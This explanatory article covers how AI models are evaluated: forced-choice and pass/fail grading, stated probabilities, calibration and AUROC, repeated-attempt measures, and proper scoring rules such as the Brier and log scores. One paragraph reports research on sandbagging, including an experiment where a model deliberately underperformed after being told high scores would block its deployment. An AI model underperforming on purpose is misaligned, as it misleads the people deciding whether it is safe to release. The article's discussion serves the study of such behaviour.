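# Forced-choice answers and stated probabilities in the evaluation of AI systems

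## How AI systems are tested and what a stated probability is

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, one short piece at a time. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Developers and outside researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a known way of checking the result. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer or a finished task and nothing for anything else, then report the percentage of points won. A tester can also ask a model for a probability and score it against what turns out to be true, as people have long done with weather forecasters. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

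### Marking a question and a software task

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. One of the easier questions, from high school mathematics, asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B. Someone who only subtracts 25 from 100 would choose A, which leaves out one end of the list.

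In the original procedure, the prompt ends with the word "Answer:", and the model assigns each of the letters A to D a probability of coming next. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and nothing else affects the score. If the correct answer is B, a model that puts 0.97 on B gets one point, and so does a model that puts 0.30 on B and 0.29 on A, but a model that puts 0.29 on B and 0.30 on A gets none.

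*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes a second common procedure, cloze scoring, in which the tester attaches each option to the question separately, without showing the model the others, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option. In other tests, the model writes out its reply. Under the standard prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of marking schemes borrowed from education, the model must give one letter and an explanation, and is told that a correct answer earns one point and an incorrect answer earns zero.

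All of these are forced choice, meaning that the model must give one answer and cannot express doubt. Forced-choice tests usually use pass/fail grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer or finished task and 0 for anything else. The format and the grading are separate decisions, so a tester may allow abstention, where the model can decline to answer (for example, by writing "I don't know"), and still give that reply 0, the same as a mistake.

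Software tasks get the same kind of mark but require much more work. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, about 195 words long on average, and the project's entire code, on average 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file listing which lines to change and how. The grading program applies the patch and runs the project's own tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human programmers made their fix and passed afterwards, and typically another fifty or so check that everything else still works. The task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated feature scores 0, the same as an empty file. Later benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer have longer and harder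 tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes success on SWE-bench in these terms.

A zero usually means that the model could not do the task, but it can also come from sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Pass/fail grading records deliberate and honest errors the same way. Researchers worry that a capable model could sandbag to mislead the people who decide whether it is safe to release. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without the added instruction, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*,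 a 2025 study from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones did.

### Asking for a probability

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for both an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, the probability that the answer is correct. In its prompt, 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among the four options. A reply to the question about the list might then be the letter B and the number 85. The 85 is a stated probability, a number the model writes for how likely an answer is to be right. Research papers mostly call it verbalized confidence.

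A system can also be asked for a probability when a question has no options to choose from. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ask for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. About three quarters of the questions require a short written answer. For a software task, the equivalent would be the probability that the patch passes all the tests.

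In each of these cases the model still gives one answer with one number attached. The tester can instead ask for a probability for every option. *Check The Scoreboard* does this by prompting the model to give the choices weights that sum to 1. Suppose the answer is B at 60%. That number alone doesn't show how the model would divide the remaining 40%. The full set could be 0.38 on A and 0.01 each on C and D, which would mean that the model has the arithmetic nearly right and is unsure only about the end of the list. Or it could be a little over 0.13 on each of the other three, in which case B is little more than a guess. A model that finds A and B equally likely can also give 0.5 to each instead of choosing between them.

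Asking for a probability on every option requires somebody to list the options first. That is easy for an exam question but impractical for a software patch, which could take countless forms. The two requests also differ in how low a stated probability can sensibly be. With four options, at least one must have a probability of 25% or more, so a model that picks its likeliest option and then states 10% has contradicted itself. When a model gives probabilities for all four, 10% on one of them is ordinary.

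Either kind of reply needs a scoring rule that gives honest probabilities the best expected score. The usual choices are the Brier score, based on squared error, and the log score, based on the logarithm of the probability.

### Three sources of a confidence number

Besides what a model writes, evaluators can look for its confidence in the output layer, the last stage of the computation, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The token probability of an answer is the probability this layer gives to the answer's words or letter. A lettered option has a single probability. A longer answer has one per token, and multiplying them penalizes length. For example, three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.36. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) therefore uses the geometric mean, which is 0.71 in this example.

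The third source is repetition. Most models pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Sampled agreement is the share of runs that give the same answer; if seven out of ten runs give 76, it is 0.7. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this measure is coarse because its precision depends on the number of runs. Ten runs can produce only multiples of 0.1, and they take ten times as much computation as one.

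Testers often choose a source based on what they can access. Companies that sell their models over the internet frequently withhold token probabilities, but anyone can ask for a stated probability, and it is the only one of the three that a chatbot user is likely to see. It is also the most indirect, because the 85 in the reply above is itself generated text and need not equal the probability that the output layer gave to the letter B. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all three on the same questions and adds a fourth signal, the hedging words in the model's prose. The sources can disagree, so readers need to know which one produced a "confidence" figure in order to interpret it.

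### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

A single answer can hardly show that a stated probability is wrong, because answers given a probability of 85% should still be false 15% of the time. Judging stated probabilities therefore takes many answers, and there are two separate things to judge.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of right answers. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states a probability of 70%. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table below shows three invented models that give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and differ only in the probabilities they state.

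| Answer | Result | Flat model | Graded model | Inflated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |

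The flat model is perfectly calibrated, because its stated probability is always 60% and it is right six times in ten. But its probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to check, because right and wrong answers all get the same one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same case of a constant 60% to argue that good calibration does not enable a model to catch its own errors.

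The graded model is calibrated too: four of its five answers at 80% are right, and two of its five at 40%. But here the probabilities also help separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted only the answers above 70% would keep five, one of them wrong, which lowers the error rate from 40% to 20% but also discards two right answers.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the graded model, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. For the flat model, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

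The inflated model ranks the answers in the same order as the graded model, so it has the same AUROC of 0.71, but its average confidence is 90% and only 60% of its answers are correct. A model is overconfident when its stated probabilities are higher than its share of correct answers, and underconfident when they are lower. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The inflated model is off by 15 points in its upper group and 45 in its lower group, for an ECE of 30 points. The other two models have an ECE of zero.

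Overconfidence of this kind is in one respect the milder fault, because a tester can correct for it if it is consistent. The tester would learn that this model is right 80% of the time when it states 95%, and 40% of the time when it states 85%. The flat model cannot be corrected this way. Real models fall between the two. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a quarter of its answers wrong. Cutting its error rate to 5% by abstention meant withholding 52% of its right answers.

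Developers rarely publish such figures, though doing so would take little effort, since both measures need only a confidence number and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included calibration, though they gave results on dozens of benchmarks.

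### How training shapes the numbers

Two stages of training matter here. In the first, the model works through a very large body of text, including books and websites, and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Training then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Since many passages could continue in several ways, the model does best by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs. This gives some reason to expect sensible token probabilities, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that those of large models of the time were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. In the second stage, the model writes whole replies, and training reinforces those that earn a reward. The reward may depend on which reply people prefer, or on an automatic check that the final answer is correct. The simplest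 check is pass/fail, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, whatever confidence the model states. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that this second stage tends to damage calibration even as accuracy improves.

How much information does a test lose when it records only a chosen answer, or only a pass or a fail? How much of that information can a tester recover by asking for probabilities and scoring them properly? And how far can anyone trust those probabilities if the model was never rewarded for getting them right?

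## What a single chosen answer leaves out

Four probabilities that add up to 1 can describe a model's beliefs about a four-option question. Forced choice reduces them to the letter of the most likely option (the argmax), and pass/fail grading reduces that letter to a 1 or a 0. Very different beliefs can produce the same letter, because the most likely option's probability can be anywhere from just over 0.25 to 1.

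The table shows the beliefs of three invented models about a question whose correct answer is A.

| | A (correct) | B | C | D | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | A | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | B | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 get the same mark, though model 1 is barely better than a random guesser and model 2 is nearly certain of the correct answer. Model 3 gets no mark and so ranks below model 1, though it nearly ruled out C and D and gave the correct answer a much higher probability than model 1 did.

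### Lucky guesses, partial knowledge and near ties

Model 1 got its point mostly by luck. If it has similar beliefs about 100 questions and is well calibrated, it will get about 28 right, and each of those will count the same as a right answer from model 2. The guessing would be apparent from the total, but not from a single right answer.

Even the total score may not reveal partial knowledge. A model that can always narrow four options down to two, but never further, scores about 50%. So does a model that knows a third of the answers for certain and guesses blindly on the rest, since it gets a quarter of the remaining two thirds right by chance. If users could tell which third the second model knew, they could rely on those answers completely, but none of the first model's answers is more reliable than a coin flip.

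Marking an answer wrong loses information too. A model that puts 0.97 on B gets the same zero as model 3, but someone who saw model 3's probabilities would look the answer up, while someone who saw 0.97 on B would probably act on it and be wrong. The model's developer also can't tell from the mark whether the model lacked the knowledge or firmly held a false belief.

Near ties make the mark unstable. If slightly rewording the question moved 0.01 of probability from B to A, model 3's mark would go from 0 to 1. But model 2's probability on A could drop from 0.97 to 0.28, leaving it as uncertain as model 1, without changing its mark.

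### When position passes for an answer

Model 1's slight preference for A might not reflect even weak knowledge. Some models favor an option because of its position in the list. A model that had no information about the answer but slightly favored the first option could produce the same numbers, and it would get the point whenever the test's writer happened to list the correct answer first.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test and chooses A whenever it doesn't know. It scores 100% on questions where A is correct and 60% on the rest. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, its total is 70%, the same as if it had guessed at random on the questions it didn't know. But if A is correct half the time, its total rises to 80% with no change in what it knows.

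A tester can check for a position preference by asking the question again with the options in a different order. A model that can answer the question will choose the same option under its new letter, while a model with a position preference will tend to choose the old letter again. When option probabilities are available, the tester can also average them over four orderings that put each option in each position once. If model 1's lead comes only from position, the correct answer will get a probability of 0.28 in first position and 0.24 in each of the other three, for an average of 0.25, which is chance.

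### An audit of four benchmarks

In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) examined 1,000 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage) and CommonsenseQA. They used three fairly old open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and read the token probabilities of the letters A to D instead of recording only the chosen answer.

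They described each question with two numbers. The first is the probability of the winning option. The second, normalized residual entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads the remaining probability over the other options. To calculate it, they rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, computed their entropy (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*), and divided by the maximum possible entropy, which is log₂ 3 when three options remain. The result is 1 if the three are equally likely and 0 if one of them has all the remaining probability.

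The winning option's probability and the entropy of the other options together distinguish all three models in the table. Model 1 has values of 0.28 and 1, model 2 has 0.97 and 1, and model 3 has 0.50 and 0.10. Model 3's entropy is low because its other probabilities, after rescaling, are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A value this low means that almost all the probability outside the winning option is on a single alternative.

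The models gave most of their answers on ARC and CommonsenseQA a probability close to 1, but their probabilities on MMLU and HellaSwag varied much more. Average residual entropy ranged from 0.49 on CommonsenseQA to 0.57 on ARC, so the models usually treated some wrong options as more plausible than others. This matters less on ARC, where the probability left for the other options is often tiny. More is left on MMLU, and the percentage of right answers doesn't show how the models divided it.

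The same question could have high residual entropy for one model and low for another. Song and Park found that residual entropy had near-zero correlations between models, so they did not use it to judge individual questions. A tester therefore cannot use other models' responses to infer which alternatives a model gives substantial probability.

They also put the correct answer in the same position throughout each benchmark, first A, then B, C and D, and measured the average distance between questions on the two numbers. On ARC, this distance fell from 0.404 to 0.357 when the correct answer was always A or always D. On the other three benchmarks, it changed by at most 0.014. This is only weak evidence against position preference, since a model could switch its answer on many questions without changing the average distance.

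In another test, Song and Park replaced the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the correct answer obvious. When models still chose wrongly, they flagged the question for human review. The flags partly matched errors that experts had identified in MMLU, though the substitution itself can also cause a model to fail. Pass/fail grading cannot record that a question is faulty, so it marks down every model that doesn't make the same mistake as the test writer.

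### Objections to the multiple-choice format

Some critics think the list of options is itself a large part of the problem. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that multiple choice should not be the standard format for evaluating language models. Choosing a good answer from a list is a different skill from producing one, and models that can do one do not reliably do the other. People also rarely need a chatbot to choose from a list. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of users' requests to ChatGPT asked it to evaluate or compare something, but multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, and 71% of the tasks that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. These figures date from 2023 and 2024, and the spread of coding agents since then has probably moved everyday use even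 further from multiple choice.

They also object to marking one answer correct when several are reasonable. One commonsense question asks whether Ash, who passes a test on the second try, will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The answer key has "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found a different one most plausible. In the study this example comes from, raters preferred a supposedly wrong option more than 20% of the time. A model asked for probabilities could express that all three answers fit, but the tester would still have to score those probabilities against one key.

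A correct choice may not show the ability being tested. Balepur and colleagues draw on education research in which students can choose correctly without fully understanding the material, and reveal the gap only when they have to write an answer. Scores on reading-comprehension questions also partly reflect what the reader already knew about the subject of the passage. Language models can sometimes beat random guessing when they see only the options, which means that the wording of the options contains clues to the answer. Some models were also trained on the test questions. GPT-3's training data included 45% of those in RACE, a reading benchmark.

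Probabilities would not solve those last two problems. A model that has memorized a leaked question can be correctly confident in its answer, and scoring that confidence will not show that it memorized the answer instead of reasoning.

The paper proposes two changes that keep most of the convenience of multiple choice. One is to remove the options and have the model write a short answer. The other is to keep the options but require an explanation. In the paper's example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It chooses "fuel", but its explanation correctly calls them forms of energy. A grader who saw only the chosen letter would conclude that the model did not know the answer. Explanations are harder to grade than letters, however, and the paper leaves open how to grade them reliably. The authors still think multiple choice is useful for testing comprehension and the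 ability to judge factual claims, provided that test writers follow the standards that professional examiners use.

### One run of a task

A single pass or fail on a software task loses information in much the same way, even though the task has no list of options. A model may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, so a pass could come from a model that succeeds nine times in ten or one that succeeds four times in ten.

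Averaging over many tasks doesn't fully solve this. Two models can each pass 70 of 100 tasks on one attempt per task but differ in consistency. The steady model always solves the same 70 and never the other 30, while the erratic model has a 70% chance of solving each task. Repeating the whole test four times would show a large difference between them.

| | Passed on one attempt | Passed at least once in four | Passed all four times |
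|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Erratic model | 70% | 99% | 24% |

If attempts are independent, a model with probability *p* of passing a task passes it at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, which researchers call pass@k, and passes it every time with probability *pᵏ*, written pass^k. A programmer who can test ten patches and discard the bad ones might prefer a model whose results vary between attempts. Someone who wants software to run overnight without supervision would be safer with a model that passes the same tasks every time, as long as the work consists of those tasks.

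Google DeepMind has built a benchmark around this difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, uses 544 elementary questions, many of them about pictures. For one picture of several coffee mugs, the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three variants with the same logic but different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers ran every question six times without web search or code tools. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

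The top five of the 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, and each of them solved every family at least once. But on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 73.7% of families, and the weakest model for 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues found that every model solved more families at least once than it solved all 16 times, with a gap ranging from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

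Astra's errors must cluster in a small number of families. If it had the same 97.8% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it did so for 92.4% of families. A warning attached to the right questions could therefore prevent many of its mistakes, but a single-attempt score doesn't identify those questions.

Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. Rojas also notes that small error rates add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake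 is more likely than not to fail a 23-step task.

The exam does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers deliberately selected for weak spots. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models answered it incorrectly at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, so the questions were not trivial for people either. Repeating a question can only catch errors that vary between attempts, so it would not catch a model that miscounts the same mugs in the same way every time.

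Publicly available chatbots also change their answers from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then assessed the answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But the charity found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

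Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, and some of the variation may have come from updates to the chatbots or changes in the news. Full Fact also found weaknesses that had less to do with chance. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere on subjects where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Asking again the next day might not expose that kind of error, because the chatbot may leave out the same caveat each time.

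All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models only because of how researchers scored them. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. As accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The strict measure in Humanity's First Exam has an even stronger effect of this kind. If every attempt had the same chance of success, what would look like a breakthrough on a chart, a rise in the share of perfect families from 44% to 85%, would require an increase in that chance only from 95% to 99%.

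### What forced choice does well

Forced choice has lasted for good reasons. Balepur and colleagues trace multiple choice to 1914, when Frederick Kelley introduced it as an efficient way to test children's reading. Automatic marking later made it suitable for mass exams. It has similar advantages for testing AI, since a program can mark thousands of answer letters almost instantly and apply the same rule to every model, including those whose developers withhold token probabilities. The tester also does not have to trust a model's self-reports.

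Forcing a choice can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show when a model is allowed to decline. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to 1,000 four-option questions. A tester who accepted this would conclude that it had no knowledge of the answers. If the tester then makes it choose and it gets 400 right, that conclusion is clearly wrong, because blind guessing would get about 250 right, with a standard deviation of about 14. Forcing a choice is therefore useful when a test is meant to measure a model's knowledge, such as dangerous knowledge of chemistry, rather than whether its answers are safe to rely on.

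The strongest argument for forced choice is that luck largely cancels out over a long test. For a calibrated model, average accuracy equals average confidence. Of the answers to which it gives a 90% probability, 90% are right, and the same holds at every other level, so the number of right answers equals the sum of the probabilities. A tester who knows that a model is calibrated can therefore learn its average confidence by counting its right answers. If the tester needs only the average, one attempt at each of 1,000 questions also gives a more precise estimate than ten attempts at each of 100.

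A model whose average confidence equals its accuracy can still be miscalibrated. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on half of its answers and 40% on the other half, but is right 60% of the time on both. Its average confidence is also 60%, but it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

Even when a model is calibrated, its average score doesn't show which answers to rely on. A model that is as sure as model 2 (0.97) on half of a test's questions and as unsure as model 1 (0.28) on the other half would score 62.5%. A different model could get the same score by being 62.5% sure of every answer. Someone who has only the score has to treat every answer as having a 37.5% chance of being wrong, but the uneven model's probabilities would let them accept half of its answers with a 3% risk of error and check the rest.

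## How scoring rules make an honest probability the best report

Asking a model for a probability helps only if the answer matches the model's actual estimate, and a badly chosen scoring rule can reward a different number. Weather forecasters faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that forecasters could end up "playing the system" by predicting something other than what they expected, because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather.

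Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored on the squared error. His formula is an early example of a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule computes a number from a stated probability and the actual outcome. It is proper if respondents cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than the probability they believe, and strictly proper if they would expect a worse score from any other report.

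### Proofs for the Brier score and the log score

Let *p* be the probability that a model believes its answer has of being right, and *q* the probability it states. The Brier score is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so lower is better. The model expects the first with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected loss is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

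Once the model has chosen an answer, it can change only its stated probability *q*, which affects the expected loss only through the term (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the model's actual confidence in that answer. That term is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. If the model's confidence is 70%, its expected loss is 0.21 when it states 70%, 0.25 when it states 90%, and 0.30 when it states 100%.

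The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out true. With its sign reversed it becomes log loss, for which lower is again better: −ln *q* if the answer is right and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. The expected loss is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and its slope as *q* changes is

−*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

The slope is negative when the report *q* is below the belief *p* and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For a belief of 70%, the expected log loss is 0.61 for the honest report, 0.76 for a report of 90% and 1.39 for a report of 99%. It is infinite for a report of 100%, because that report gives zero probability to an outcome with a 30% chance under the belief, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

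### Scores that reward exaggeration or ignore it

Squares and logarithms may look needlessly complicated. A simpler scheme would give *q* points for a right answer and 1 − *q* points for a wrong one, so that a model stating 70% earns 0.7 or 0.3. Its expected score is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*.

The expected linear score is a straight line in the stated probability *q*. If the probability the model believes, *p*, is above 0.5, the line slopes upward and the best report is 100%. If *p* is below 0.5, the best report is 0%. A model that believes 70% expects 0.58 points for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%. Scoring by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome has the same effect, since that difference is 1 minus the linear score.

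Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, a RAND Corporation report, showed the same thing for tests with more than two options. Some teachers let students divide 100 points among the answers and scored them by the number of points on the correct one. Each point adds to the expected score the probability of the answer it is placed on, so a student gets the best expected score by putting all 100 points on the most likely answer. The teacher then learns no more than from an ordinary multiple-choice test.

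Another simple scheme gives one point if the stated probability is on the right side of 50%. This scheme doesn't push reports to the extremes. A model that believes 70% has an expected score of 0.7 whether it states 51%, 70% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore classify this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but every report on the same side of 50% has an equal one, so any other incentive to sound sure can determine which probability the model states.

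Pass/fail grading of a multiple-choice question is the same rule with more options. It gives a model a reason to choose the answer it thinks is most likely and no reason to reveal anything else. Experimental economists use this rule deliberately. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) explain in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* that paying people only for predicting the correct event is a good way to learn which event they consider most likely, even if they dislike risk.

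### From weather forecasts to examinations

Brier tried his score on ten real forecasts of rain. His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one-event score used in the proof above. The ten forecasts scored 0.19. It had rained three times in ten, and a forecaster who knew only that would have done best by stating 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. Brier expected that forecasters who wrote down only zeros and ones would soon discover they were fooling nobody but themselves. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained on only about half of the occasions to which forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more, so they were not well calibrated at the time.

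The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti applied the same idea to exams. In 1965 he wrote, "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible" (quoted in Leclercq and Poumay, 2004, *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*). He compared ways of answering and marking a test question by how well they separate levels of partial knowledge, and argued that only a person's subjective probabilities give a response and its score an objective meaning.

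Leclercq and Poumay's data from Belgium show how common partial knowledge can be. In a vocabulary test, 3,905 students entering university each gave 45 answers and rated their certainty in each one on a six-level scale. Students were both right and more than 50% certain on only 33% of the answers. On another 20% they were more than 50% certain but wrong, which the researchers call dangerous knowledge. The researchers class the remaining 47% as unusable because the students were not sure enough to act on them.

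For years they used a scheme with 12 possible values, which encouraged some students to give 60% certainty to every answer because that seemed to offer the highest score for the least risk. The researchers wrote that those students were playing "a quite different game" from the one intended.

The best-known general treatment of the subject is a 1971 paper by the American statistician Leonard Savage. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary, reproduces most of the paper's practical section in English. Savage named Brier's article as the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules. He thought that exams scored with such rules would take longer per question but separate students better, and that the greatest benefit would be educational. He argued that ordinary tests teach people to act as if they were certain when they are only fairly sure, and to treat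 any opinion that isn't strong as worthless.

Savage's result, which built on work by John McCarthy in 1956, describes all the proper rules. For a score where higher is better, a curve can show an honest respondent's expected score at every belief *p*. For any fixed report *q*, the expected score is a straight line in *p*, because it is the score for a right answer times *p* plus the score for a wrong answer times 1 − *p*. That line meets the curve at *p* = *q*, where the report is honest. The rule is proper if the curve is convex, meaning it bends upward like a bowl, and each line is tangent to it. The curve then lies above the tangents, so a respondent who believes *p* and reports something else has a lower expected score than an honest one.

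The picture explains the earlier examples. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, the curve is −*p*(1 − *p*), and the gap between curve and tangent is (*q* − *p*)². For the zero-one score, the curve is a V. All the tangents along one side of the V are the same line, so all reports on that side of 50% tie. The linear score also has a bowl-shaped curve, but its lines cross the curve instead of being tangent to it, so some dishonest reports have a higher expected score than the honest one.

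Any smooth bowl-shaped function gives a strictly proper scoring rule, so there are infinitely many. The spherical score, another rule in regular use, is the probability given to the correct answer divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007) made Savage's result rigorous and extended it from lists of options to forecasts of any quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. Gneiting and Raftery write that the word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in the 1970s the approach became a principled way to judge forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

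### Scoring the three models

Both proofs extend to questions with several options. The Brier score becomes the sum of the squared errors over all options, and its expected value is Σ(*qⱼ* − *pⱼ*)² + 1 − Σ*pⱼ*², which is again smallest when every *qⱼ* equals *pⱼ*. Log loss remains −ln of the probability on the correct option. Reporting the *qⱼ* instead of the honest *pⱼ* raises its expected value by Σ*pⱼ* ln(*pⱼ*/*qⱼ*), which is never negative and is zero only when every *qⱼ* equals *pⱼ*.

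The table gives scores for the three invented models whose beliefs about one question ranged from near-ignorance to near-certainty. The correct answer is A. Model 3, for example, put 0.49 on A, 0.50 on B and 0.005 on each other option, so its Brier score is 0.51² + 0.50² + 0.005² + 0.005² = 0.510. The last two rows add a model that gives every option 0.25 and one that puts 0.97 on B and 0.01 on each other option.

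| | Probability on A | Mark | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.691 | 1.27 |
| Model 2 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Model 3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.510 | 0.71 |
| Even guesser | 0.25 | 0.25 on average | 0.750 | 1.39 |
| Confidently wrong model | 0.01 | 0 | 1.921 | 4.61 |

Model 3 was marked wrong and model 1 right, but model 3 has the better score under both rules. Model 1 does only slightly better than the even guesser. The two wrong answers, which pass/fail grading marked the same, have very different scores. The scores are also more stable than the mark. Shifting 0.01 from B to A would change model 3's mark from wrong to right, but would only improve its Brier score from 0.510 to 0.490.

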